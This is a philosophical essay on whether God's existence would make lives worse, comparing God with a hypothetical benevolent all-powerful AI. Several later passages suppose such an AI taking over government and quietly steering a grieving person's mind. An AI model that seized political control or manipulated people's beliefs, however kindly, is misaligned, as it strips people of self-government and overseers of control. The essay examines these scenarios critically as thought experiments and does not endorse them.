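Theists can also point out that if God exists there is more to understand, since people could ask questions about God himself. Maitzen answers by comparing how much people have learned about God since 1200, by which time Anselm and Maimonides had done their work, with how much they have learned about nature since Copernicus published in 1543. He thinks they have learned so much more about nature that theology looks like a poor substitute for studying it. If the answers will come only in the next life, he counts the wait as a further drawback, though it would be a small one to somebody who expected to live for ever.

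Some theologians hold that the universe is intelligible only because a mind made it, and Maitzen rejects that too. Among other things, he argues that belief in God gives us no extra reason to trust our senses, because he denies that God's goodness would rule out deceiving us. But even if he is right, this shows only that we don't need God to understand things, which a pro-theist can accept.

The philosopher Roberto Di Ceglie raises three objections to Lougheed's argument: that nobody could understand everything, that doing so wouldn't benefit us, and that God could give us a complete understanding of what matters most. Lougheed answers that understanding comes in degrees, so we can have less than we might have had, even if we could never have had all of it. He also says that he doesn't value understanding only for its consequences, and that his argument allows God to tell us enough about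 important spiritual matters.

The reply about degrees saves the argument but makes it hard to say what people lose. If they would never have reached the barrier, it deprives them of no knowledge. Most inquiry has nearer goals anyway. A researcher can still find out why some spleens fail to heal, and her answer is no less useful if the laws of chemistry go back to a divine decision. The people with the best reason to complain are the few who want to explain why there are any laws at all.

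Maitzen has a separate worry about practical research. If demons caused seizures, doctors could not realistically expect to get better at treating them, whereas brain research has a chance of curing them. He admits that our world isn't chaotic in this way even if theism is true. His worry therefore counts against a God who constantly intervenes or lets spirits do so, but not against one who leaves the work to us.

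An all-powerful AI would not put magic at the foundation of the universe, so scientists could keep asking ever-deeper questions. But they could be fairly sure that the AI already had better answers.

### An AI that does the work as a matter of course

Most theists can answer the argument that an all-powerful overseer makes human effort redundant by saying that God rarely does our work for us. Defenders of an all-powerful AI could not give this reply, because people would probably build the AI to do their work. If it were a better surgeon than any human and could be in every hospital at once, a doctor would know that her patient would live even if she went home.

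An AI could hold back, as Swinburne's God does, so that people stay responsible for one another, but a benevolent AI could reasonably do this only where failure would do little harm. It might leave gardening and amateur dramatics to us, but not surgery. A hospital that locked away a cure so that its doctors would feel needed would be doing something terrible. God might have an excuse for withholding help, because he could make it up to people after they died, but an AI couldn't.

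Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who wants people to build it only if they can make it safe, discussed this question in two posts on the website LessWrong. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) is about Iain M. Banks's novels, in which vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation, the Culture. Banks's humans lack nothing except the sense of being useful, and Yudkowsky thinks the Minds have replaced them as the main actors in their own history. He would prefer that the first superintelligence not be a person at all, so that people wouldn't be overshadowed by somebody greater.

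This would deal with part of the problem, since being outshone by a person can hurt in a way that being outperformed by a crane does not. But the boy would recover without the doctor whether or not the AI was a person, so the doctor would still be redundant under Yudkowsky's proposal. If only a person can care about us for our own sake, the proposal would also rule out an AI that is benevolent in the full sense.

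*Free to Optimize* (2009) discusses how a superintelligence could help people without taking over. The essay starts from the legal principle that courts should follow precedent, so that people know what the rules will be and can plan. A superintelligence could similarly improve the background rules of life and then leave people to act within them, instead of steering each person's life towards the best result. For example, it might make ruptured organs heal by themselves, which people would treat as a fact of nature.

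The suggestion is attractive because people already live happily with similar changes. Vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and doctors don't regret having no smallpox patients. But the AI would still have to decide how much danger to leave in the world. If it removed every serious danger, nobody would need rescuing, and if it left some, it would be letting some people die to give others the chance to perform rescues. Yudkowsky's rules make human choices count for more within the limits the AI sets, but those limits would probably exclude the efforts that matter most to us now.

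In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what people might have left to do after technology has solved all our practical problems. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which nobody needs to work for a living, from deep redundancy, in which most other activities have no practical point either. People without jobs could still keep fit, learn languages and bring up their children. But if a pill kept them fit, a device taught them Portuguese overnight and a robot looked after toddlers better than they could, they would lose the practical reasons for doing those things too.

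Bostrom thinks that such a life could still be very good. People could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also take on artificial purposes, as golfers do when they try to get a ball into a hole with a club. He draws on Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". People could also have purposes that come from their ties to others and to their traditions, such as singing at a grandmother's birthday because she wants to hear her grandchild rather than a better singer.

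Purposes that come from our relationships seem the strongest answer to redundancy, because only a particular person can do certain jobs. Nobody else can apologise for what you did or keep a promise you made. The doctor could still sit with the frightened boy, and if he wanted her and not a machine, her presence would matter for a reason unrelated to skill. The answer is weaker if the boy comes to prefer the machine, and a machine that cared about him and never got tired might be very good company.

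Games are a less convincing substitute. They can be absorbing, and people already climb mountains that have cable cars. But those climbers return to people who need things from them, and few people have tried living without that. The doctor might be happy playing chess all day, but it would be odd to say she had lost nothing, since she used to save children.

### Whether people would keep trying

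The arguments so far concern whether effort would matter, but people might stop trying even if it did. In *Divergent Effects of Activating Thoughts of God on Self-Regulation*, Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons (2012) tested how reminders of God affect motivation, in several experiments with 353 students in all. In one, engineering students unscrambled sentences, some of which contained words such as "divine" and "sacred". They then had five minutes to make as many words as they could from a set of letters, a task the researchers described as a predictor of success in engineering.

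Students who had seen the religious words made fewer words, but only if they had said beforehand that outside forces might influence their careers. This fits the idea that people try less when they think someone else may settle the outcome. In other experiments, the reminders helped people resist temptation. For example, people who cared about healthy eating ate fewer cookies after reading a short passage about God.

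Later attempts to replicate similar experiments give reason for caution. An influential experiment had reported that religious words made people share more money with strangers, but Gomes and McCullough (2015) did not find this effect. In 2020, Will Gervais and colleagues twice tried to replicate a study, co-written by Laurin, in which reminders of God had made people more willing to take risks, and found no such effect. These studies measured generosity and risk-taking rather than effort, but they used the same kind of reminder. Even a reliable result would only show the effect of thinking about God for a few minutes, which atheists and believers can both do whether or not he exists.

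Evidence about AI is more direct, because the help is real. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (2025), Suqing Wu and colleagues ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. Participants did a writing or ideas task, either alone or with an AI model, then a different task alone. Those who had used the AI produced better work on the first task but had no advantage on the second. When they then worked alone, their motivation fell by 11 per cent on average and their boredom rose by 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout changed little.

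These participants lost interest after the AI's help ended, which is nearly the opposite of living with an AI that is always available. The tasks were also short, and nobody's welfare depended on them. The results suggest that ordinary work can feel dull after powerful help, but not that people would stop caring about work that mattered to them.

Professional Go players already live with superior machines. Lee Sedol, who lost four games out of five to the program AlphaGo in 2016, retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity he couldn't defeat. Other professionals kept playing. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves from 71 years of professional games and found that players made better decisions after superhuman programs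 appeared. But Go is a game, so its players were never needed in the way doctors are.

Mathematics is closer to the case that matters, because mathematicians want to establish things that nobody knows, and AI systems can now write proofs of new results. Mathematicians have faced something similar with a human rival. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston recalls that as a young man he proved so much so quickly about geometric structures called foliations that others left the field, telling one another that he was cleaning it out. When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he spent more time teaching others how he thought, and many joined in. He came to believe that mathematicians had wanted his ways of thinking more than his proofs.

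Thurston explained the unease about the proof of the four-colour theorem similarly. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check far more cases than a person could. Thurston thought that people who disliked the proof mostly believed the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true. If he was right about what mathematicians want, an AI that only published proofs could leave them with nothing worth doing in one field after another, but they would still have worthwhile work if it also explained its ideas. Even if the AI proved a theorem in a second, a mathematician might spend a year coming to understand it, and the AI couldn't do that for her.

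This answer works for people who want to understand, but not for people who want to be first. Thurston's rivals could also move to a subject he hadn't reached, whereas people competing with an all-powerful AI could not. The answer doesn't help the doctor much either, because she didn't operate on the boy to understand his spleen.

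## From a lost good to a meaningless life

A mathematician who wanted to be the first to prove a theorem, and now never can be, has lost something she cared about. She may still have a marriage, a garden and students who need her, and few people would call her life meaningless. Losing some privacy or independence likewise makes a life worse in one respect, but a life can be worse in several respects and still be well worth living. An anti-theist who thinks God's existence would make somebody's life meaningless has to explain how one such loss could have that effect.

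### A life built around one good

Kahane suggested in 2011 that some people have made the pursuit of independence, understanding, privacy and solitude so much a part of who they are that their plans would stop making sense if they had a superior and were never alone. Theists sometimes say that life has no meaning if God doesn't exist. Kahane reversed this, saying that if God does exist, "the life of at least some would lose its meaning". He considered this the strongest defence of Nagel's hope.

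Imagine two women who dislike having a boss. One complains about hers on the bus home and has forgotten him by dinner. The other left her family's church at seventeen, built up a boatyard on her own, and thinks of never having had a master as the best thing she has done. If God exists and is everybody's superior, the first woman has lost very little, but the second has had a master all along and was wrong about the thing she was proudest of.

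As Kraay and Dragos point out, the idea comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams's objection to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever has the best results overall. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and he knows that if he refuses, someone keener on the work will take it. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams thought this treated George's deepest commitments as one more quantity to add up. He later called the commitments that give someone a reason to go on living "ground projects", and argued that nobody has to give them up just because doing so would have better results overall.

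*The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a study of Williams's scattered remarks, cites his complaint that utilitarians treat moral feelings as mere unpleasant experiences, when such feelings show what a person thinks is right or wrong. The boat-builder could say the same about her dismay at the thought of God. It expresses her judgement that having no master is worth more than having a kind one, so telling her the feeling would wear off doesn't answer her.

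Williams's example is an imperfect model. Utilitarians ask George to take the job, and he can refuse. God's existence isn't a request, so it can't be unreasonable in the way Williams thought utilitarianism was. But the example does help Kahane, because George can admit that things would go better if he took the job and still have good reason not to want it.

### Penner's argument

Penner turned Kahane's sketch into a formal argument. By a meaningful life he means, roughly, one that an ideally rational person would consider worth living on reflection. Without one intermediate step, the argument is:

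1. If God's existence would keep a person from goods that she thinks a meaningful life requires, it would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life.
2. If God's existence would keep her from what she thinks is a meaningful life, it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.
3. God's existence would keep her from some of those goods.
4. So it is rational for her to prefer that God not exist.

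The first premise depends on how much of each good a person needs. Suppose a meaningful life takes 10 units of independence, and people could have up to 20 without God but only 15 if God exists. God's existence would then leave them with less independence but no less meaning. Penner uses a case like this to explain why the argument must concern only losses that leave a person with less than she needs.

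Kraay challenged the second premise with an example that Penner reports. In it, if God exists, a mother's life is meaningless but her children will be blissfully happy forever. It seems selfish of her to prefer that God not exist. Penner answers that the children's bliss either gives the mother's life meaning or doesn't. If it does, her life isn't meaningless, and the example is contradictory. If it doesn't, a perfectly good God would hardly secure some people's bliss by making someone else's life meaningless.

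The first half of this answer is too quick. Her children's happiness might give the mother some meaning, but not enough to make her life meaningful. So Kraay's example shows that the second premise is too strong. Losing what gives your life meaning is a strong reason to prefer that God not exist, but other people's happiness can outweigh it.

The second half undermines the argument it was meant to defend. If a perfectly good God would never let anyone's life be meaningless, his existence can't make the boat-builder's life meaningless, though she may think it has. Kraay and Dragos reach a similar result from the patient-centred restriction, under which, if God's existence made someone's life absurd, that person must gain something from the absurdity in the end.

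### Being wrong about what matters

Penner's main objection is that people are often wrong about what makes their lives meaningful. Someone may get everything she worked for and more, find life less worth living than before, and conclude that she had been mistaken. The anti-theist's argument is about what a person thinks she needs, so it shows at most that her preference fits her other beliefs. Penner calls this internal rationality and considers it a fairly weak kind of justification.

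The boat-builder could reply that she has already lived the life she values and knows it is good, unlike someone who only dreams of being famous. But she doesn't know that she has lived without a master. If God exists, she has had one all along and has found her life meaningful anyway. Unless she is already sure that God doesn't exist, her experience can't show that she needs a world without God.

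In 2017 Lougheed proposed an objective version of the argument, which concerns the goods that make lives meaningful regardless of what anyone thinks. He answered Penner that few people would deny that privacy or independence can contribute to a meaningful life. That is hard to dispute, but the argument needs a much stronger claim. Music can also contribute to a meaningful life, yet plenty of people who dislike it have meaningful lives. If independence merely contributes, God's existence would make some lives less meaningful than they could have been, which is another narrow conclusion.

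Penner replied to Lougheed in 2018, but an objection in his 2015 paper already creates difficulties for the objective version. Penner argues there that God's existence would only prevent people from having these goods completely. Children become more independent as they grow up, whether or not God exists, and nobody would be completely independent in a godless universe either, since everyone has parents. Solitude can also be nearly complete even if God exists, because many people who long to feel God's presence never do. A defender of the objective version would have to show that a meaningful life requires the last bit of independence or solitude that God's existence rules out. This is much less plausible than the claim that some people believe they need it.

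### Projects that cannot succeed

Kraay and Dragos also question the step from an impossible goal to a meaningless life. If God existed, people could still strive for complete independence or understanding, but they would be bound to fail. Thomas Hobbes spent years on the impossible task of proving that π is a fraction, and Isaac Newton worked hard at alchemy. Neither man's life was meaningless, partly because they did other things as well. So Kahane's argument applies at most to people who devote their lives mainly to the impossible goal. Kraay and Dragos suppose, "or pretend", that there are such people.

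They then invent Schmobbes, who does nothing with his life except try to prove what Hobbes tried to prove. They think his life could still be rich and fulfilling. But Schmobbes is probably fulfilled only because he doesn't know that the proof is impossible. If somebody had explained this to him at forty, he could hardly have carried on.

Another example is more favourable to Kahane. A man writes to his brother every week for thirty years, not knowing that his brother died in the first year. He enjoys writing the letters, and they may be good, but most of their point was that somebody would read them. If God exists, the boat-builder's pride could lose its point in the same way, even if she never learns that he does. But the letters were only one part of the man's week, and the boat-builder has her work as well as her pride, so these losses need not make either life meaningless.

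The argument also works in the other direction. If God doesn't exist, a nun who has given her life to prayer has been praying to nobody. Anyone who accepts that God's existence would ruin the boat-builder's life should probably accept that his non-existence ruins the nun's. Kahane can accept this, since he claims only that some people would be worse off if God existed. A person's reason to hope that God does or doesn't exist may therefore depend largely on how she has already chosen to live.

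### Preferring what is worse

The boat-builder might agree that God's existence would be better overall, even for her, and still prefer that he not exist. Kahane thinks such a preference can be justified, because reasonable preferences often reflect what is better but don't have to match it exactly. Kraay and Dragos agree that it can be reasonable to prefer what is worse.

A father may hope that his daughter gets the last place at a music school, even if he thinks another child would benefit more. He prefers what is impersonally worse, but hardly anyone would call that irrational. The boat-builder's preference is stranger, because she would be choosing what is worse for herself as well. But a novelist might want to publish her own ending because it is hers, even if she admits that her editor's ending makes a better book and would do more for her career. Someone could want a human life without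 God for a similar reason.

Not wishing for something better is also different from wishing against it. Kahane points out that even *Hamlet* could be improved and that we might reasonably be satisfied with what is good enough. A contented atheist may therefore feel no regret about God's absence without being committed to Nagel's hope that there is no God.

Anderson (2022) discusses a more extreme character, the Underground Man, who narrates Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864). The Underground Man imagines a crystal palace, a future society in which science has worked out what is good for everyone and supplies it. He predicts that somebody would want to kick it all down, just to live by his own foolish will again, and that people would go mad on purpose to prove that they were not piano keys. He objects that nobody in the palace would need to choose anything, though he doesn't dispute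 that life there would be comfortable.

The Underground Man makes this preference easy to understand, but his example does little to justify it. He is lonely and spiteful, and his own will has brought him almost nothing he enjoys. The novelist has a better case because she has something she wants to keep. If the boat-builder is like the novelist, she prefers a life she has made for herself, and God's existence would change what that life was. She may instead be more like the Underground Man and only want to refuse.

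### What surveys of believers measure

Researchers have often found that religious people report more meaning in their lives than other people do. This finding doesn't count against anti-theism, because it concerns belief in God and anti-theism concerns God's existence. God exists either for everyone surveyed or for no one, so the difference between the groups can't come from his existing for one and not the other. It might come from believing in God, or from worshipping regularly with the same people.

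Surveys that compare religious Americans with those who have no religion also don't separate people who believe in God from people who don't. Lifeway Research's *2025 Views of American Nones Report* (2026) covers 2,001 Americans who have no religious preference or call themselves atheists or agnostics. Only 20 per cent said they believed God does not exist, and another 23 per cent weren't sure. Most of the rest believed in a god or gods of some kind.

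In the same survey, 68 per cent disagreed that religion was important in their lives and 23 per cent agreed. Most of these people therefore don't build their lives around religion, but this doesn't show that any of them have built their lives around God's absence, as the Meaningful Life Argument requires. Someone who never thinks about God would probably be surprised to learn that he existed, but most of her plans would still make sense.

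A 2019 report from Understanding Unbelief, a research programme that studied atheists and agnostics in six countries, found that only a minority of them in each country thought the universe was ultimately meaningless. In five of the six countries, though, they were more likely to think so than other people were. This is evidence against the claim that people who don't believe in God must find everything pointless, but it doesn't show whether those people would be better or worse off if God existed.

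Asking unbelievers whether they wish God existed would come closer to the subject. Kahane has the impression that atheists who have considered the matter tend to be pro-theists, but he gives no count. One of his examples is Bertrand Russell, a lifelong critic of Christianity, who told a lover that he felt a terrible pain in searching for something beyond what the world contains. If Penner is right that people easily mistake what they need, even a careful count of the atheists who have this wish wouldn't show whether it is justified.

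### Projects that need human self-government

Few people devote their lives to complete privacy, but many, such as campaigners for democracy or national independence, devote theirs to self-government. The Meaningful Life Argument should therefore apply to more people if we replace God with a benevolent AI that nobody can overrule, and compare life under it with a future in which people govern themselves.

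Suppose a woman has worked for thirty years for her country's independence from a larger neighbour. The AI takes over, sends the neighbour's soldiers home, and lets her compatriots elect a parliament and teach their own language in schools. She has succeeded if she mainly wanted her people to be treated fairly, but not if she wanted them to have the final say over their own affairs, because the AI now has the final say, however kindly it behaves.

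God's existence wouldn't have ruined her project in this way. Gandhi believed in God and spent much of his life working for Indian self-rule, and he saw no conflict between the two. If God leaves politics to human beings, a parliament can have the final say among them even though God is more powerful. An AI that ran the world, by contrast, would be a political ruler, as the empire was.

Some projects would succeed under the AI, but that could also leave people without a purpose. In his *Autobiography*, John Stuart Mill recalls asking himself at twenty whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and felt that he had nothing left to live for. Someone who has spent her career fighting malaria might feel like this after the AI eradicates it. She has suffered a loss, but unlike the independence campaigner, she got what she was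 working for. Projects that don't depend on who governs, such as bringing up a child or learning the cello, needn't lose their meaning because an AI takes over, although the AI might make the effort feel less necessary.

The argument is also stronger in the AI case because anyone who thinks that self-government gives her life meaning has had some experience of it and knows that no machine was in charge at the time. The boat-builder can't be as sure that she has lived without God. If God exists, her project could never have succeeded, whereas the campaigner's could have until somebody built the AI.

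### People born after the change

Kraay and Dragos point out that people's life plans depend on their circumstances and could have been different. They object to Kahane that, even if God exists, the boat-builder might have grown up wanting something else, and then God's existence wouldn't have made her life meaningless. This reply seems weak for the boat-builder as she is, since it doesn't help her to know that she could have had other hopes. It is much stronger for people who haven't been born yet.

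A child who grew up under the AI would always know that it was in charge. She might become a cellist or a nurse, but she probably wouldn't set her heart on national sovereignty, just as children now don't set their hearts on becoming medieval knights. If the argument is about the projects people actually have, as it is for Kahane and Penner, the loss falls mainly on people who were adults when the AI took over, and it ends when they die.

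This generation has no exact counterpart in God's case, because if he exists, nobody lived before him. People can build their lives around his absence only because they don't know he exists. If his existence had always been obvious, they would presumably have made other plans, as children growing up under the AI would. So Kahane's form of the Meaningful Life Argument is strongest against a hidden God and a newly arrived AI.

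On Lougheed's objective version, by contrast, if independence really contributes to a meaningful life, then someone born under the AI has a less meaningful life, even if she has never wanted more independence. But each such person is harmed less than the campaigner, who loses what her life was about. The cellist born forty years later lacks one thing that might have made a good life more meaningful.

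It is also hard to say that the AI has made the cellist worse off. Such a large change would affect who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without it. If her life is worth living, she can't complain that she would have been better off without the AI, because she would never have existed. Any complaint on behalf of people like her would have to be impersonal.

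### Whether getting used to it is an answer

Suppose that ten years after the AI takes over, the campaigner conducts a choir, has made new friends, and says she can't remember why she cared so much about sovereignty. She may have discovered that she was wrong about what her life needed, as Penner thinks people often do. Or she may have stopped valuing sovereignty because she can't have it, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

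We can't tell from her happiness alone whether she learned something or resigned herself. It would help to know whether she changed her mind because conducting turned out to be more worthwhile than politics, or only because politics had become hopeless. If the AI offered to step down and she found the idea exciting, her contentment was probably mostly resignation. If she thought about the offer and preferred to stay as she was, she had more likely learned something.

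The AI's own influence makes her contentment harder to trust. A benevolent AI would want her to be happy, and it would know which books and friends were likely to take her mind off her defeat. Without doing anything dishonest, it might change her mind more than any reason could. It might also treat her grief as a symptom to relieve, when the grief expresses a belief about what is worth having. Williams accused utilitarians of the same mistake. She can find out whether her belief is true only if the AI leaves her free to go on grieving.

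People born after such an overseer appeared would have no loss to get over. They would be more like the grandchildren of emigrants, who are at home in the new country's language and can't read their grandfather's letters. It would be silly to insist that these grandchildren must secretly be unhappy, and their contentment is a good reason to deny that their lives are meaningless. But it doesn't settle whether they are missing something worth having. Their grandfather wasn't wrong to mourn the language, and they do lack something he had.

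The cellist may be content only because she grew up under the AI and never learned to value self-government. But people today learned to value it from their parents and schools. If her upbringing is a reason to discount her contentment, ours is a reason to be less sure that we couldn't live meaningfully without self-government.

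## Weighing the losses against what an overseer would provide

The cellist who grew up under the AI has no say in who governs her, but she has probably never lost a friend to malaria or war. To judge whether an overseer would make things worse overall, we have to weigh such gains against the losses of privacy, independence and useful work. Philosophers have mostly discussed the gains that God would bring, so we begin with those and then consider which of them a machine could match.

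### What pro-theists count as gains

Penner and Lougheed argued in 2015 that God would improve the world much as a good person improves a neighbourhood. In their example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Carl's car breaks down on the highway and he has no phone. If Susan, a good person, stops and pays for a tow truck, things go better than if Carl has to walk for help in poor health. Good intentions aren't always enough, though. George tries to stop for Carl, but his brakes fail and he runs Carl over. Tom finds Carl in a burning car and isn't strong enough to open the door. God would have equally good intentions and would always have the power to carry them out. Penner and Lougheed conclude that, other things being equal, a world with God is better than one without him.

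Other things may not be equal, because Susan drives away afterwards, while God would stay. It is also unclear how much God would help, since some people burn to death in cars. A pro-theist can still say that God adds value to the world, but she can't assume that he adds it the way Susan does.

A pro-theist might say that God would rule out gratuitous evil, meaning evil without a justification. She needn't explain why God let a particular driver die, as she would if she were defending God's existence, because she claims only that the death had a justification if God exists. Penner and Arbour argued in 2018 that atheists who reject God because of gratuitous evil ought to be pro-theists, since they believe God would have prevented it. Their argument supports pro-theism only in that respect. An atheist can agree that God would have kept a fawn out of a forest fire and still think that his existence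 would have been worse for us overall.

According to Kahane, pro-theists who aren't devout tend to mention final justice and life after death. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whom he quotes, would like there to be immortality, and rewards and punishments for people who don't get them in this life. But McGinn also finds it oppressive to think of a God who watches and judges everything, so Kahane calls him an ambivalent pro-theist. Kahane thinks some form of cosmic justice probably follows from God's existence, but he is less sure that immortality does. Theists believe in immortality because of revelation, and perhaps God values people more as creatures who don't last.

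Some pro-theists also argue that God is infinitely valuable and that any world containing him is too. That value would outweigh any loss of privacy, but it would also outweigh any other finite loss, because infinity minus any finite number is still infinity. A world with God and a genocide would then be no worse than the same world without the genocide, which is hard to believe. Kahane adds that a godless universe might be infinitely large and contain infinite value. Unless someone can explain how to rank such worlds, God's infinite value can't settle whether we should want him to exist.

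### Whether the gains depend on God

Even if these gains are real, we might not need God in order to have them. Kahane argues roughly as follows:

1. God's existence would necessarily make things better in some important respects and worse in others.
2. We could have most or all of the benefits without God.
3. So some possible godless worlds offer most or all of the benefits and none of the costs.
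4. So the worlds we should most prefer are godless.

A law of karma could reward and punish people over many lives with nobody in charge of it, and heaven could exist without a ruler. Kahane says that someone who wishes for eternal bliss should wish for independence as well. He thinks this gives even theists a strong reason to regret that God exists.

Kahane's conclusion concerns the best worlds we can conceive of, and he thinks it very unlikely that ours is close to being one. He can therefore accept that God would improve on the universe as naturalists describe it. He points out that preferring a toothache to a broken leg doesn't mean you want a toothache, and you might likewise prefer God to the naturalistic universe without wanting God to exist. This describes such a person's wants fairly, but it is little help to anyone who thinks that God and the naturalistic universe are the only serious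 possibilities. Kahane accepts that theism deserves more attention from someone in that position.

In *Axiarchism*, Hendricks (2022) thinks that pro-theism clearly wins if the alternative is simply that no all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God exists. He considers whether anti-theists could narrow the gap by choosing a better alternative, such as a universe that exists because its existence is good. People could only wish for such a universe, or for Kahane's karmic worlds, but they might one day be able to build a benevolent AI.

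Lougheed once agreed with Kahane that a being slightly lesser than God could supply the usual goods. According to Miksa's *Becoming Perfect and Other Axiological Advantages of Theism* (2026), he partly changed his mind in 2022. Lougheed now suggests that cosmic justice requires an all-knowing being, who would take away our privacy whether or not it was God. This is plausible, since a judge who didn't know why you had done something couldn't give you exactly what you deserved.

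Kahane could answer that karma doesn't know anything. It might respond to a cruel motive as a compass needle responds to a magnet, without anyone reading your mind. Kraay has suggested to him that justice would be more desirable if it came from God, because an impersonal force can't blame or forgive. Kahane doubts that the difference matters, though the victim of a crime might well disagree. A defender of an all-powerful AI can't appeal to karma, because the AI wouldn't be a law of nature. It could give people what they deserved only by finding out what they had done and why.

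### Goods that only God could give

Miksa tries to answer Kahane with goods that no lesser being could provide. He defends a form of theism much like Catholicism, in which people who freely choose God see him directly after death and share in his nature while remaining separate persons. Since God is perfect, Miksa argues, sharing in his nature makes them perfect. They also have a loving relationship with perfection itself, and they know they have become perfect, which he compares to knowing you got full marks in an exam. He adds a fourth good, a relationship of perfect trust, which Lougheed had already recognised.

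Miksa thinks that even a very slightly imperfect being couldn't supply these goods, because perfection differs in kind from near-perfection. Someone who has done one small wrong is closer to innocence than a murderer is, but can never be innocent again. Likewise, he says, a being that was ever imperfect can never count as perfect. He also takes perfection to include existing necessarily and depending on nothing else, so nobody, however powerful, could create a perfect being.

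This standard creates a problem for Miksa's own view. Everyone who reaches heaven was once imperfect and depends on God, so by this standard nobody there is perfect either. Miksa answers that people in heaven become like God by sharing in a perfect nature that already exists. That might be a very great good. But if this good consists in being like God, it seems to come in degrees, and a nearly perfect being might offer something close to it.

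A relationship with God is a better candidate for something only God could give, because people care about who they are close to as well as what that person is like. A widow wouldn't feel that she had her husband back if she met a man who closely resembled him. Kahane isn't attracted by a relationship with a supreme being and says that atheists can be indifferent to such goods. But Penner's point that people are often wrong about what they need applies to Kahane too, so he might be missing something even though it doesn't attract him.

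Ballard (2025), in *Our lives go better in a world created by God*, describes a benefit we would have in this life. Relics gain value from their links with historical people and events. If God made and sustains the world, Ballard argues, the world gains value in much the same way, and our lives go better because the things we spend them on matter more. One of his examples is discovering that an old sketch on your wall is by Leonardo da Vinci. You would have reason to think it worthier than before, even if you never meant to sell it. He holds that greater makers bestow more worth, so a world made by a lesser deity would have less worth.

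Luck (2026), in *Does a world created by God have more bestowed worth?*, objects by imagining a genie who instantly makes Aladdin as good an artist as Leonardo. Aladdin then paints a portrait as good as the *Mona Lisa*, but Luck thinks it has none of the *Mona Lisa*'s bestowed worth, because Aladdin made no effort to become great. If bestowed worth depends on such effort, God bestows none by creating the world, since he has always been perfect, and a lesser god who had worked to become good would bestow more.

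Luck's other objection is that two great makers may bestow more worth than one. If your sketch were by Leonardo and Raphael together, you might value it even more. He then imagines near-gods, each as good as it could be without being God. One, for instance, can do everything God can except directly create a tin of baked beans. If their contributions add up, infinitely many near-gods could bestow as much worth on a world as God would.

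Ballard could reply to the first objection that Aladdin owes his greatness to the genie, whereas God owes his to nobody. We admire a singer's natural voice although she did nothing to get it, and we might admire it less if a surgeon had given it to her. So the trouble with Aladdin's painting may be that his talent isn't really his own, rather than that he didn't work for it. Luck's example of two babies is harder to answer. One has saints for parents and the other has sinners, but hardly anyone thinks the first is worth more. Luck concludes that bestowed worth may not exist, or may not extend to people. Ballard might still be right about landscapes and buildings, which would make caring for them more worthwhile, but much of the meaning in our lives comes from other people.

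### What a benevolent AI could supply

Kahane's lesser beings can be anything we can conceive of, but an AI would be a machine in a world it hadn't made. So even if a lesser god could supply a good, an AI might not be able to.

| Good | Could a benevolent AI supply it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable help | Yes | It could cure diseases, prevent wars and get to most accidents in time |
| Final justice | In part | It could compensate living victims, but not dead ones |
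| Life after death | In part | It could lengthen lives, but not bring back everyone who has died |
| Perfect trust | In part | People could have good reason to trust it, but couldn't be certain of it |
| No gratuitous evil | No | It couldn't undo past suffering, and it could make mistakes |
| Worth that comes from the world's creator | No | It didn't create the world |
| Union with perfection | No | It wouldn't be perfect |
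| Infinite value | No | Nothing about being a very capable machine would make it infinitely valuable |

Reliable help is the one good that an AI might provide more fully than theists expect God to, at least before death. The AI would open the door of Carl's burning car. God, if he exists, has not intervened in many such cases, and theists trust that he had a reason and will put things right later.

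The AI could not make amends to people who had already died. If it ended all pointless suffering tomorrow, it would have done more good than anyone in history, but the children who died in the Lisbon earthquake would be no better off. God could make it up to them, which is the main reason the AI can't replace him as a source of justice.

Immortality is a less clear case. Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, asks whether religious promises of salvation would lose their distinctiveness if people could live for ever through technology, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil envisions. They would lose some of it, since many people just don't want to die. But Kahane quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who thought we most miss the promise of going on after death and meeting the people we have loved. A widower of ninety might gladly accept a thousand healthy years from an AI, but he would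 spend them without his wife. Even if the AI could build a copy of her from letters and recordings, he could reasonably doubt that it was her. The AI also couldn't promise him eternity, because it might run out of the energy it needed to keep him alive.

The things an AI made might also have little of the worth Ballard describes. Luck cites research by Bellaiche and colleagues, who found that people consider AI art less worthy than human art, partly because they value the effort that goes into making art. So if an AI replanted a forest, people might value it less than one that volunteers had planted, even if they couldn't tell the two apart.

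### Whether a good God would leave anyone worse off

Some philosophers think that God's existence would have no drawbacks, and so that there are no losses to weigh. Tooley (2018) claims in *Axiology* that the world would not be better in any respect if God did not exist. He and Schellenberg both hold that a perfectly good God would never leave things worse than they need be. If they are right, an anti-theist has to conclude that there is no God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schellenberg adds that even a small drawback, such as the loss of some privacy, would be evidence for atheism.

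Azadegan, in *Antitheism and Gratuitous Evil*, applies similar reasoning to people whose lives would lose their meaning if God existed. God could easily prevent this by revealing himself, so that nobody built a life around his absence, or by convincing them that limited privacy is enough. If he does neither, their misfortune looks gratuitous. Azadegan accepts that there may be gratuitous evil, rather than concluding that there is no God, and thinks some good comes of it. In the Bible, Abraham pleads with God to spare Sodom and Job complains to God about his suffering, and Azadegan thinks they could do this only because they couldn't see God's reasons. He thinks an anti-theist can likewise find new meaning in rebelling against God, as Sartre and Nietzsche did.

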